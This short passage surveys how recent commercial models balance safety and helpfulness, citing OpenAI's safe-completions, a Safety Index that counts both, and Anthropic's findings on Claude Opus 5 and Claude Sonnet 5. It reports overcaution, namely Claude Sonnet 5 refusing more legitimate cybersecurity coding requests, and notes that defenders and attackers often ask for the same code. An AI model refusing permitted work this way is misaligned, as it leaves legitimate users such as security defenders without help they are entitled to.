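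Recent commercial models show similarly mixed results. OpenAI's safe-completions improved both safety and helpfulness on some types of prompts, and Artificial Analysis now counts both in its Safety Index. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 rarely gives harmful answers to single harmful requests and has one of the lowest false refusal rates of any recent model. In tests of cybersecurity-related coding, however, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Cybersecurity requests are hard for any reward model to judge because defenders and attackers often ask for the same code.
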